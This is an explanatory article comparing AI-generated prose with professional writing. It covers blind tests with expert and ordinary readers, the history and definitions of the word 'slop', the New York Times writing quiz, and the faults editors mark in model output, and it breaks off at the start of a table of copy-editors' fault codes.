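# Why AI-generated text grates on expert readers: the gap in perceived quality between model output and professional writing

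## What is being compared, and what "slop" means

A language model is a computer program that can write because it has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to write emails, reports, news copy and fiction. Their prose is usually fluent and grammatical. Many ordinary readers like it, sometimes more than professional writing, but many writers, editors and critics find it poor.

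In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three 2024 language models to write excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of a celebrated author such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. Readers then saw one human and one machine excerpt side by side, without labels, and chose the better written. Judging the same passages, the 28 expert readers chose the model's excerpt about a quarter of the time, while the 516 general readers, all with college degrees, chose it somewhat more than half the time.

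There are several competing explanations for why expert readers dislike AI-generated text. The prose may be worse in ways that take training to notice. It may be acceptable one page at a time but tiresome by the hundredth page. Or experts may object to machine authorship itself, and be able to recognise it without a label.

### How a language model writes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), based on the text so far. After "She put the kettle", the word "on" gets nearly all the probability, while after "Her mother's house smelled of", it is spread over dozens of candidates. The program picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, a thousand or so times for an essay.

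Developers first train the model on web pages, books and other documents. The result is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. If asked a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, which they call post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning is a kind of post-training in which a model learns to imitate chosen example texts, typically requests paired with good replies. Chakrabarty and colleagues used it in a separate arm of their experiment. They bought the complete works of thirty living authors, cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had a model describe what happens in each passage. They then trained thirty versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one per author, to write the passages from the descriptions. The results above come from models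 that were only prompted, meaning they were given written instructions and sample passages but were not themselves changed.

In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these choices by scoring answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

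"AI writing" in a study therefore means the output of a particular model, after particular training, in response to a particular prompt. The human writing also depends on the task. The writers in this experiment earned $75 an excerpt for imitating another author's voice on prescribed content, with twenty sample passages to consult. Chakrabarty and colleagues set no time limit, and they defend the task as real composition because the writers chose the words, syntax and framing. That is fair, but comparing AI text with what novelists write in their own voice, on subjects they choose, would be a different test.

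### Expert readers and ordinary readers

An expert reader, in this research, is someone who writes, edits or criticises professionally or has trained to do so. Researchers have no direct test of the ability to judge writing, so they rely on proxies. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 28 candidates for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest American degree for practising creative writers, reasoning that a good writer is likely to be a good reader. The same candidates wrote the human excerpts. None judged their own, though writers from similar workshops may well favour one another's style. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) hired professional copy-editors for *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* to mark faults in news articles and short answers, using a list based on the definitions of 19 specialists in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy. Other researchers use critics and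 literary scholars. "Experts" may thus be aspiring novelists in one paper and copy-editors in another, and the two groups may not dislike the same things.

The ordinary readers are not a cross-section of the public either. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and accepted only native-born residents of Britain and the United States with a degree and a perfect record on earlier tasks. These readers had no training in creative writing or literary analysis.

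The experts agreed with one another more than general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. On writing quality, the MFA readers reached 0.41 and the general readers 0.08. General readers did not choose at random, since as a group they clearly leaned towards the machine, but knowing one reader's choice on a pair helps very little in guessing another's. The experts' higher agreement is equally consistent with a trained eye for quality and with a taste that people acquire together in similar classrooms.

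Judging prose is also a different skill from recognizing that a machine wrote it. Shaib and colleagues note that some people who know AI text well can reliably identify it by its quirks of structure and vocabulary, even without training. Such a person might be a heavy chatbot user with no special feeling for prose, while a superb editor who never uses chatbots might miss the signs. Human writing can also strike a reader as slop, and plenty of AI writing does not.

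In practice, judging quality is hard to separate from detecting AI writing. A blind test removes the label but not the style, so an expert who recognises a model's habits can still identify its writing. That reader may mark a passage down because it is weak or because a model wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues required two or three sentences of explanation, with evidence from the text, for every choice. This helps, but a reader who has guessed the author can still find a sentence to object to.

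### Two ways of measuring quality

In a blind pairwise test, a reader sees two texts and must pick the better one without knowing who or what wrote them. Chakrabarty and colleagues randomised the order of the pairs and which text appeared on the left, so that habits such as favouring the first text would cancel out. The reader's choice doesn't show how much better the chosen text was, or whether the reader thought both were dreadful or both superb.

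Studies often report the results of such tests as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human's, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. With only two options, each of these odds is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds and makes a preference look larger than the share of votes does. For prompted text, the ratio on writing quality was 0.13 among the MFA readers, or about 27 votes in 100 for the machine, and 1.82 among the general readers, or about 57 in 100.

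The other common measure is an average rating. Each reader scores each text, say from 1 to 10, and the researchers average the scores from many readers. Ratings can show that both texts in a pair are bad, and they let researchers rank hundreds of texts without comparing every pair. But readers use scales differently, and a mean of 7 may come from ten readers who all gave 7 or from five who gave 10 and five who gave 4.

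Pooling votes raises the same difficulty. In the prompted arm of the experiment, three MFA readers and 19 general readers judged each pair. If all 22 votes count equally, the AI text wins with about 53 per cent. This total hides the experts' strong preference for the human text because there were fewer experts than general readers.

### The word "slop"

"Slop", the usual insult for bad machine-made content, is much older than computers. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) traces the word from soft mud in the 1700s to food waste, as in pig slop, and then to rubbish generally in the 1800s. The pig-feed sense appears earlier in a 1747 essay that complains, on behalf of pigs, of the "nauseous Slop" of distillers and brewers, cited in *Ask LLOG*, a June 2026 discussion on the linguistics blog Language Log. According to Oxford University Press' *Oxford Word of the Year* (2024), people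 applied the word to overly sentimental literature from at least the mid-nineteenth century. An 1897 book review, also cited in *Ask LLOG*, mocks Americans for "reading slop" whenever they are not reading what London approves.

Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, searched archives of the forum 4chan and found "slop" there in February 2010. Through the 2010s, users applied the word to films and other culture they thought lazy and homogenised. These dates count against the theory that the internet sense derives from an antisemitic coinage that appeared on 4chan in 2016.

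The AI sense of "slop" seems to have begun as a reaction to the image generators of 2022 (The Star, 2024). It was in print by January 2024, when a *Rolling Stone* article mentioned "AI-generated slop". O'Toole (2024) included that article among the early citations collected in *Word: Slop* for the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In May 2024, a user of the social network X predicted that "slop" would become the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Two days later, the software developer Simon Willison took up the idea in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024), giving as an example a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists.

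Oxford's lexicographers put "slop" on their 2024 word of the year shortlist after measuring a 332 per cent rise in its use for language-model output, though "brain rot" won. Merriam-Webster's editors made "slop" their word of the year for 2025, and the American Dialect Society did the same in a vote on 9 January 2026. *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (Zimmer, 2026) explains that the society had considered "AI slop" a year earlier, and that "slop" could now stand alone because people understood the AI part. People had also begun to use the word beyond AI, for anything of little value produced in bulk.

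Definitions of slop differ. Merriam-Webster's editors define it as low-quality content made with AI, "usually" in quantity. The Dialect Society defines it as low-quality, high-quantity content that is typically, but not necessarily, produced by AI. Willison defines it by conduct, as content that someone generates mindlessly and pushes on people who did not ask for it, and he stresses that not all AI content qualifies. Someone who calls a text slop may therefore mean that it is poor, that it was mass-produced without effort, or that a machine made it.

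All three appear in ordinary use. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", mostly about images and video. The most common complaint, with 305 instances, was about defects in the content, such as fused limbs or incoherent plots. Another 43 instances concerned feeds full of the same recycled material, and 35 concerned the lack of a human maker. One user supported the message of an AI image but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Several of the forums were devoted to mocking AI content, so the proportions are poor evidence of what the wider public thinks, and the focus on images and video makes them even poorer evidence about prose. The posts do show that objecting to machine origin is a separate complaint, which better pictures would not resolve.

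Language models seldom produce obviously clumsy prose, so poor quality in writing needs a more exact description. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) calls it "superficial competence", a polish that would once have taken real skill, with little substance, craft or intention to communicate beneath it. Kommers, Duede and colleagues doubt that any formal definition will ever separate slop from other work. The study by Shaib and colleagues supports this doubt. When three editors judged whether the same texts were slop, their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, which is essentially no agreement. The editors applied the label to only about a third of articles, which lowers that statistic, but a measure that allows for this still gave no more than 0.21.

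Kommers and colleagues also question whether critics' contempt should settle the matter. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch, formulaic goods for the masses. The songs are now part of the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has a museum. This precedent is a good reason for critics to be modest but a weak reason to expect slop to be vindicated, since most of the kitsch of 1939 never gained similar recognition. People also don't always use the label to express dislike. In *What is slop?*, Wickham (2026) describes a video he made with AI from one short prompt as "100% slop" and says he loves it.

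The complaint that text is mass-produced is about effort and volume, so evidence for it has to come from many texts. Kommers and colleagues use "asymmetric effort" to mean that the content took far less work than it would have without AI. A competent page made in ten seconds is slop in this sense, even if a reader who saw it alone would admire it. The related complaint that a style has become too common also requires evidence from many texts, because it depends on what else the reader has seen.

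Scientific American has observed that people increasingly apply the word "slop" to all things AI, whatever their merits. Someone who uses it this way has no reason to change their mind when a model wins a blind test, because the test hides what they object to, which is that a machine wrote the text. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that all their readers judged unlabeled text, and they leave open whether the same preferences would hold if readers knew which text came from a machine.

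## Blind tests of AI and human writing with experts and ordinary readers

Researchers began to run blind tests on chatbots and similar models in 2023, and for two years the results seemed to contradict one another.

### Conflicting results, 2023 to 2024

Experts generally preferred human writing by a wide margin, but ordinary readers often didn't. In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, readers who mostly had little background in poetry rated a language model's poems above those of famous poets, including Shakespeare.

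To find out why such results differ, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, collected five public sets of rated stories, totalling 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Most of the 1,056 stories in the largest set were written by machines, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated them. The other four sets are listed below with the rate at which readers favoured the AI text.

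| AI text | Human text | Readers | AI text favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses by BART, a small model that predates ChatGPT | Synopses by average writers | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Stories by 12 models, all from one prompt | Five stories by writing students | 10 literature students | 23.0% |
| Film synopses by GPT-4 | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 6 editors, scholars and instructors | 13.1% |
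| Stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Stories from *The New Yorker* | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

The *New Yorker* comparison used twelve one-sentence plots, each with one published story and three machine stories. For each story, the judges answered 14 yes-or-no questions adapted from a standard test of creative thinking. In the Pron comparison, the novelist and GPT-4 wrote synopses of about 600 words for imaginary films, and the judges rated them for qualities such as originality and narrative voice. The literature students thought the best commercial models matched or beat the human writers on fluency and coherence, but the humans did better on creativity and humour.

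The weakest model in the table did best, so model quality cannot be the main reason for the differences. From the top row to the bottom, the readers also become more expert and the human writers much stronger. A critic who prefers Pron to GPT-4 and a business student who prefers BART to an average writer might have agreed completely if they had read the same texts.

### Two kinds of reader

Marco and colleagues argue that most of the conflict comes from differences among readers. In their view, readers want different things, and an AI text does well when it has what a particular reader wants. They see no single standard of good writing that some judges perceive better than others.

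They measured 17 features of every story, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, ease of reading, variety of themes, swings in mood, and how predictable the wording was to another language model. They then described a reader's liking for a story as a weighted sum:

Uⱼ(xᵢ) = wⱼ₁xᵢ₁ + wⱼ₂xᵢ₂ + … + wⱼ₁₇xᵢ₁₇

Uⱼ(xᵢ) is how much reader *j* likes story *i*. Each x is the amount of one feature in the story, and each w is how much the reader cares about that feature. The total for a story is the sum of x times w over all the features, and the reader's favourite is the story with the highest total.

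Suppose readers judge stories on only two features, ease of reading and variety of rhythm. Story A scores 0.9 for ease and 0.2 for rhythm, and story B scores 0.4 and 0.9. A reader who gives ease a weight of 0.8 and rhythm a weight of 0.1 values A at 0.74 and B at 0.41. A reader with the opposite weights values A at 0.25 and B at 0.76. The two readers rank the stories in opposite orders, though neither has misread anything.

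Marco and colleagues estimated the weights in this formula indirectly. For each reader, they took pairs of stories that the reader had scored differently and trained a program to predict the favourite from the differences in features. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, predicted better than a simple weighted model, so they used each feature's importance to the forest's predictions as a stand-in for the reader's weight. Importance scores don't show whether a reader wants more or less of a feature, so they inferred the direction by comparing the average features of AI and human texts with each group's choices.

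Finally, the 101 readers were sorted into two groups by their importance scores, using a program that had no data on who was an expert. Marco and colleagues call one group surface-focused and the other holistic. The business students and Mechanical Turk workers mostly fell into the surface-focused group, and the critics and writers into the holistic one. The literature students were split between them.

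The surface-focused readers cared most about sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The AI synopses that the business students tended to favour had longer, more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary, yet scored as easier to read. The holistic readers cared more about variety of theme, rhythm and rhetoric, and about how feeling changed through a story. The human stories they favoured were less cheerful on average, with larger swings in mood and looser links between sentences.

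It is encouraging that the expert and ordinary readers separated without any information about their backgrounds, but each group had read different texts. A feature can only predict a reader's choices if it varies among the stories that reader saw, and the features that separate *The New Yorker* from GPT-4 are unlikely to be the ones that separate BART from average writers. Some of the apparent difference between readers may therefore come from the stories they read. The study also had only 13 professional critics and writers, compared with 68 business students. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations rather than causes, and that their features leave out things such as allusion and narrative framing. A better test would have experts and ordinary readers judge the same texts.

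### Both groups judge the same pairs

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran such a test in their imitation experiment. With the help of five doctoral students in English, they chose 50 acclaimed authors, from Ernest Hemingway to Han Kang. For each author, three of the 28 trained writers wrote one imitation each, as did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024. This produced 150 human excerpts and 150 machine excerpts.

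Both texts in each pair covered the same events. For Ottessa Moshfegh, the task was to write a 250-word passage in which the narrator buys a television with a video recorder, tapes the news coverage of the September 11 attacks and watches it over and over. Readers chose the better-written excerpt. In a separate task, they saw Moshfegh's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to her style. When judging quality, readers always compared the machine's excerpt with a trained writer's imitation rather than the original, because they might have recognised the original or found it online.

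Two papers report the results, with the same experts but different numbers of ordinary readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) used 131 ordinary readers and counted one verdict per pair, decided by a majority of three experts or five ordinary readers. Their paper with Ginsburg used 516 ordinary readers and analysed every vote, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance. The table gives the share of verdicts that went to the AI excerpt. The figures for single votes come from a statistical model.

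| | Experts, majority of 3 | Ordinary readers, majority of 5 | Experts, single votes | Ordinary readers, single votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 17.3% | 56.0% | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, style | 28.0% | 47.3% | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models, quality | 62.2% | 68.9% | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned models, style | 81.1% | 80.0% | 74% | 80% |

When the AI text was produced by prompting alone, the experts preferred the human text for quality in 82.7 per cent of pairs, while ordinary readers did so in 44.0 per cent. Both groups read the same texts, so this gap must come from the readers. It is by far the best evidence that expert and ordinary readers want different things.

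Counting majority votes makes a preference look stronger, however. If three people each independently choose the human text 73% of the time, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time. Individual experts still chose the AI excerpt more than a quarter of the time.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's results describe lay judges as having a weaker preference for AI writing, or none, when the models were only prompted. This is more accurate than the claim in their abstract that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing". The 44 per cent share is 66 of 150 pairs, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in six. On style, a slight majority favoured the human writing. The 516 readers in the larger group did favour the prompted models on quality, by more than chance would explain, but the margin ranged from nothing to 62 votes in 100 depending on the model. They had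 no preference on style.

The writer Ben Mauk makes the opposite mistake in an essay on AI and narrative. He reports that both experts and ordinary readers strongly preferred the human excerpts to those of the prompted models, when only the experts did.

Among the models, the experts preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the ordinary readers preferred GPT-4o. The experts chose GPT-4o's excerpt over the human one only 12 per cent of the time.

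### After training on an author's complete works

The experts' preference reversed when the AI excerpts came from 30 fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, one per author. They now preferred the AI excerpt for quality in 62.2 per cent of pairs, and the ordinary readers did so in 68.9 per cent. On style, both groups chose the AI excerpt about four times in five.

Experts usually thought a fine-tuned model captured the author's style better than the trained writer did, but their preference for it on quality was much weaker. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between experts and ordinary readers after fine-tuning, but the difference was clear with 516 ordinary readers, who preferred the model on quality in 70% of votes, compared with 58% for the experts.

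In *AI and beauty*, Jane Wageman, who teaches English, objects to the study's design because she suspects that people write worse when asked to imitate someone else than when they use their own voice. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that imitation is a traditional way to learn to write, that many young writers do it anyway, and that the participants chose which authors to imitate. They also concede that the trained writers may not be very good mimics.

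Wageman's objection is a good reason not to conclude that fine-tuned models write better than novelists, but it does not explain the reversal. The same human excerpts, written under the same handicap, beat the prompted models and lost to the fine-tuned ones. Nor is the reversal simply due to the fine-tuning arm having 30 authors and the prompting arm 50. When Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the two arms author by author, the AI's share of quality votes was higher with fine-tuning for 24 of the 30. Those shares pool experts with a much larger number of ordinary readers, so they are weak evidence about the experts alone.

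The models might also have memorised the books, so Chakrabarty and colleagues kept each target passage out of the fine-tuning data and checked the AI excerpts for overlap with its wording. The overlap was low, which rules out copying, though GPT-4o's original training data may have included some of these books.

The 90 pairs are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they include only 30 machine texts. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which was compared with three human-written excerpts. All 30 machine texts are short, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon say their results do not extend to long works.

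Agreement among the experts rose in this arm, from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67, even though their overall vote was closer to even. They agreed fairly often about which pairs the AI had won. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts vote against whatever a machine wrote, at least when they cannot easily tell that a machine wrote it. The fine-tuned texts lacked many of the clichés and other marks that let software, and perhaps the experts, identify the prompted ones.

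### The reasons readers gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the readers' written explanations. Ordinary readers mostly praised writing that flowed well, was better organised or easier to follow. They often called a passage moving, powerful or beautiful without saying what made it so. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them.

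The experts wrote more than the ordinary readers, an average of 126 words compared with 79, and quoted the excerpts more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery, syntax and pacing, and marked excerpts down for repetition and overwriting.

In one pair of excerpts, a man called Kant has sent an email to family, friends and colleagues. An expert preferred the second excerpt because its narration took on Kant's humour and internet slang, which made him a distinct person. An ordinary reader noticed the same style but preferred the first excerpt, because the second was conversational and needed rereading.

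Experts who judged the same pair of excerpts often picked out the same details. In one pair, which imitated Annie Ernaux, a girl from a working-class family sits in an expensive restaurant. Two experts criticised one excerpt for repeatedly explaining the difference in class, and both praised the other for a short sentence in which the narrator recalls not knowing what yogurt was. In a pair about race, an expert preferred a passage describing a policeman shooting a thirteen-year-old to one that listed "police brutality, discrimination, violence", finding the abstract nouns weaker than the description of a particular child.

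Experts applying these standards did not always prefer the human writing. Imitating Marilynne Robinson, a fine-tuned model described an evening in one sentence of short parallel clauses about the falling wind, the low sun and the cooling house. One expert preferred the model's excerpt partly for the rhythm of that sentence, and thought the human version had trouble finding its footing. An ordinary reader also chose the model's excerpt, citing a beautiful image.

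The explanations broadly match the profiles that Marco and colleagues found, in which ordinary readers care about ease of reading and experts about expression. They fit less well on sentence length, since the business students tended to favour synopses with longer sentences. Perhaps readers don't mind long sentences if the whole is easy to read, as those synopses were.

People give reasons after they have reacted to a text, so those reasons may not be what caused the reaction. In workshops, trained writers learn a vocabulary for justifying their preferences that ordinary readers lack. A reader who writes only that a passage flows may be responding to the same rhythm that an expert can name.

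### The New York Times quiz

A *New York Times* quiz drew far more participants than any of these experiments. On 9 March 2026 Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", which showed readers five pairs of short passages and asked which passage in each pair they preferred, regardless of how it was written. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54 per cent preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the quiz as independent support for their findings.

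For the AI passages, the Times had Claude Opus 4.5 choose an existing piece of strong writing and write a version in its own voice. The human passages came from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, Carl Sagan's *The Demon-Haunted World*, Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* and Elizabeth Bishop's poem "The Fish".

In *AI or Humans?*, the blogger Michael Leddy (2026) points out that this gave the AI control over both sides of the contest. He also thinks that some of the human samples are not especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would recognise one of them at once, which would mean that the comparison was not blind for that reader.

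The passages in a pair also had different subjects. McCarthy's judge says that war has always existed and always will, while Claude's passage is about a boy who asks his grandfather why an old church has no roof. Bishop's speaker catches a battered old fish, while the speaker in Claude's poem buries an owl. A reader may have chosen Claude's passage over McCarthy's because they liked the grandfather or disliked the judge's opinions. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both writers the same events.

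A breakdown of the votes appears in *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong:

| Passage | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | 50% | 50% |
| Le Guin | 51% | 49% |
| Sagan | 35% | 65% |
| Mantel | 56% | 44% |
| Bishop | 52% | 48% |

The human passage won three of the five pairs and tied a fourth. The AI led overall only because of the Sagan pair, and without it the humans would have had about 52 per cent of the vote. The AI's share of the vote averages 51 per cent across the five pairs, not 54. The two figures may date from different days, or the 54 per cent may count people who chose the AI in most of their pairs. Either way, the headline result might have been different with a science writer other than Sagan.

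An individual's score on the quiz means very little. Leddy chose the human passage three times out of five, and someone choosing at random would do at least that well half the time. A random guesser has a 1 in 32 chance of choosing all five human passages, so if all 86,000 people had guessed, about 2,700 would have done it.

Several critics objected to the length of the passages. The data-visualisation site FlowingData (2026) noted that isolated short passages need no sustained coherence, and guessed that longer ones would favour human writers for now. The political scientist John Tures, in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, compares the quiz to a sprint, which doesn't show who would win a marathon. Mauk argues that nobody goes to a bookshop for a paragraph of Han Kang, and that writing a story mostly means keeping characters, motives and events straight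 over many pages. Mauk also complains that the Times introduced the quiz by saying that readers in recent studies preferred AI writing to human "works", although one of those studies, the imitation experiment, used only excerpts.

This limit applies to both the quiz and the imitation experiment, but it doesn't show that longer texts would reverse the result for ordinary readers. The *New Yorker* comparison used whole stories, and the human writers won overwhelmingly, but its readers were experts and its models date from 2023 or earlier.

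Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, suspects that people who take such quizzes are guessing which passage a human wrote and then preferring that one. Readers consistently like a text more when it is labelled as human, but they are bad at guessing. In Porter and Machery's poetry study, participants identified the author correctly only 46.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. They could evidently see a difference between the two kinds of poem, but they took the simple, clear ones for human work and the difficult ones for machine nonsense. If Read is right, people who prefer the AI passage may do so because they think a human wrote it.

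Wageman's account of taking the quiz shows that readers do sometimes guess which passage is the machine's instead of choosing the one they prefer. Wageman liked Claude's church passage better than McCarthy's, finding it plain and direct, and stumbled over McCarthy's line "As well ask men what they think of stone". But that line seemed so thorny that Wageman decided a person must have written it, and clicked on McCarthy. The guess was correct, and the AI lost a vote it would otherwise have won. For the rest of the quiz, Wageman, a lifelong reader, could think only about which passage was the machine's, and ended up clicking almost at random.

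So guessing who wrote a text can push the result in either direction, depending on what a reader thinks AI prose looks like. It is harder to say how much guessing affected the imitation experiment, where the ordinary readers explained their choices by flow and clarity. They may have simply preferred easy prose, or they may have associated it with human authors. To separate the two, researchers would have to collect preferences from readers who had no idea that AI was involved.

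Readers may prefer easy writing in blind tests even when humans wrote all of it. A commenter on Read's essay recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without the poets' names. The students tended to prefer the mediocre poems and to dismiss the difficult ones as incoherent.

Readers who examined the quiz passages closely still disagreed about them. The LessWrong post, whose author claims no literary training, defends the human passage in every pair. It praises Mantel's because each sentence justifies the one before, and faults Claude's, about a man who writes letters with several meanings, because none of its seven sentences supports another. One commenter called Claude's passage "really good" because, like the letters, it can be read in several ways. Another thought McCarthy's line on stone was perhaps the strongest sentence in the quiz, while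 the Times, in notes shown to readers at the end, had offered it as an example of clunky human phrasing.

### Which models these results cover

The expert results all concern fairly old models, which developers have since replaced. The critics who preferred Pron and *The New Yorker* compared them with text from GPT-4 and other models of its time, and the 28 trained writers judged three models from 2024. The experts' strong preference for human prose over prompted AI prose could therefore be weaker or absent for models released in 2026. Their preference for fine-tuned text was tested only with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

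More recent evidence on ordinary readers comes from the Times quiz, which covers Claude Opus 4.5, and from a study of short stories by people and by ChatGPT that several news outlets reported in August 2026. CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) links the study to Villanova University and the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, written for the Russian technology site iXBT, that the 1,682 participants thought the AI stories better written and more engaging, especially when they wrongly believed that a person had written them. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* that participants also struggled to tell the two kinds of story apart. The result agrees with the imitation experiment and the poetry study, but the participants were a general audience, so it doesn't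 show how experts would have judged the same stories.

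## The faults editors and writers mark in AI text

An editor goes through every line, so a marked-up page gives a fuller list of what professionals object to than a blind test, in which readers explain their choice by pointing to a phrase or two. Researchers have collected such pages from creative writers, who marked machine-written fiction and essays, and from copy-editors, who marked machine-written news and answers to questions.

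### What creative writers changed

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, started from published paragraphs written by people. More than three-quarters were literary fiction from *The New Yorker*, and the rest came from travel, food and personal writing in *The New York Times* and from an advice column. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a question, such as a request to describe a scene at sunset that passes into night. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 then each answered about a third of the 1,057 questions, in paragraphs that averaged 205 words. The prompt asked for originality, simplicity and subtext, and told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The writers who corrected these paragraphs still found several of the faults that the prompt had told the models to avoid.

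Chakrabarty and colleagues had eight people with training in creative writing edit 25 paragraphs each and describe every problem in their own words. The writers made about 1,600 edits and used 50 different labels, many of which meant the same thing, such as "Show don't tell" and "Unnecessary because implied". The researchers merged the labels into seven categories, and kept a category only if at least four of the eight writers had raised it. This rule keeps out one person's dislikes, but it would also drop a real fault that only the sharpest reader noticed.

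Over two and a half months, 18 writers then edited all 1,057 paragraphs and assigned each change to a category. They made 8,035 edits, about eight to a paragraph. The table gives a shortened example from their edits for each category.

| Category | What the writers objected to | Model's wording | Writer's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Words that are slightly wrong, and needless hedges | The sky "seemed to hover" | It "hovered" |
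| Poor sentence structure | Sentences that are too long or badly joined | "N. and I exchanged a knowing glance, our concern simmering beneath the surface" | "I looked at N., who knew what I was thinking" |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Repetition, and statements of what a reader can infer | An expressway is "a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" | It "cast a long shadow" |
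| Cliché | Phrases that have lost their force through overuse | Being alone "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "Her mother would never come back" |
| Purple prose | Ornate language that draws attention to itself | Sobs leave "a residue of weary resilience" | "She cried without relief" |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where a scene or fact should be | A doctor's fall begins with "a series of whispered concerns" | "Pain was Dr. Arthur Steiger's forte" |
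| Tense inconsistency | Unplanned shifts between past and present | Snowflakes "began to drift" | They "drifted" |

Awkward phrasing accounted for 28 per cent of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20, exposition for 18 and cliché for 17. The other three categories made up the rest. The writers chose "Other" only ten times, which suggests the list covers most of the faults they saw, although "awkward word choice and phrasing" could include almost anything. The labels are also imprecise. In the tense example, both versions are in the past tense, so the writer removed a weak verb rather than an inconsistency.

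Most edits were modest. About 74 per cent replaced some words with others, 18 per cent mainly cut words and 8 per cent mainly added them. Excluding outright deletions, roughly 70 per cent of the edits preserved the original meaning, according to a program that scores how similar two phrases are. Chakrabarty and colleagues admit that their cutoff for counting meaning as preserved is fuzzy.

The edits that changed the meaning are often more revealing. One model described a smoking break as "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them". The writer rewrote the break as time to think of what to say, and added that the woman had not told the others her boyfriend was black. The model's version hinted at a secret but did not contain one.

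Each writer also scored the paragraphs from 1 to 10 before and after editing. One writer's median score for the unedited paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2, so Chakrabarty and colleagues adjusted the scores to a common scale. On non-fiction, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each averaged 5.2 and Llama 3.1 averaged 5.0. On fiction, all three averaged about 4.5. The differences between models were not statistically significant. The writers corrected the same faults in all three in similar proportions, though GPT-4o used somewhat more purple prose and Llama 3.1 somewhat more unnecessary exposition.

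This does not show that the three models wrote equally well. Only one writer scored most of the paragraphs, so the scores are noisy and could hide a small difference. The trained writers in the later imitation experiment did prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, perhaps because comparing two texts reveals small differences better than scoring each out of ten, or because the task was different.

The number of edits gives some support to the scores. Paragraphs that a writer rated 2 received 10.2 edits on average, and those rated 10 received 2.4. Clichés and awkward phrases became rarer as the score rose, but unnecessary exposition and lack of specificity were about as common in high-scoring paragraphs as in low-scoring ones.

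Models released since 2024 may still over-explain. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compares a model built for fiction with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on seven storytelling tests, one of which is whether exposition is needed where it appears. All three models did relatively poorly on that test, and the two general-purpose assistants did much worse than the fiction model. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the three at making the opening situation clear and keeping control of viewpoint. These results are only suggestive, because language models and fixed rules did the scoring rather than editors, and the researchers were testing their own fiction model.

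### Faults in news articles and answers

Shaib and colleagues based the list of faults they gave their copy-editors on a survey of 19 specialists. Nine worked in language processing or machine learning and only five in writing, and eight had not encountered the word "slop" in its AI sense before. Shaib and colleagues sorted the answers into three themes and seven codes, which they revised after five copy-editors tried them out.

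| Theme | Code | Fault | Example in the editors' guide |
|---|---|---|---|
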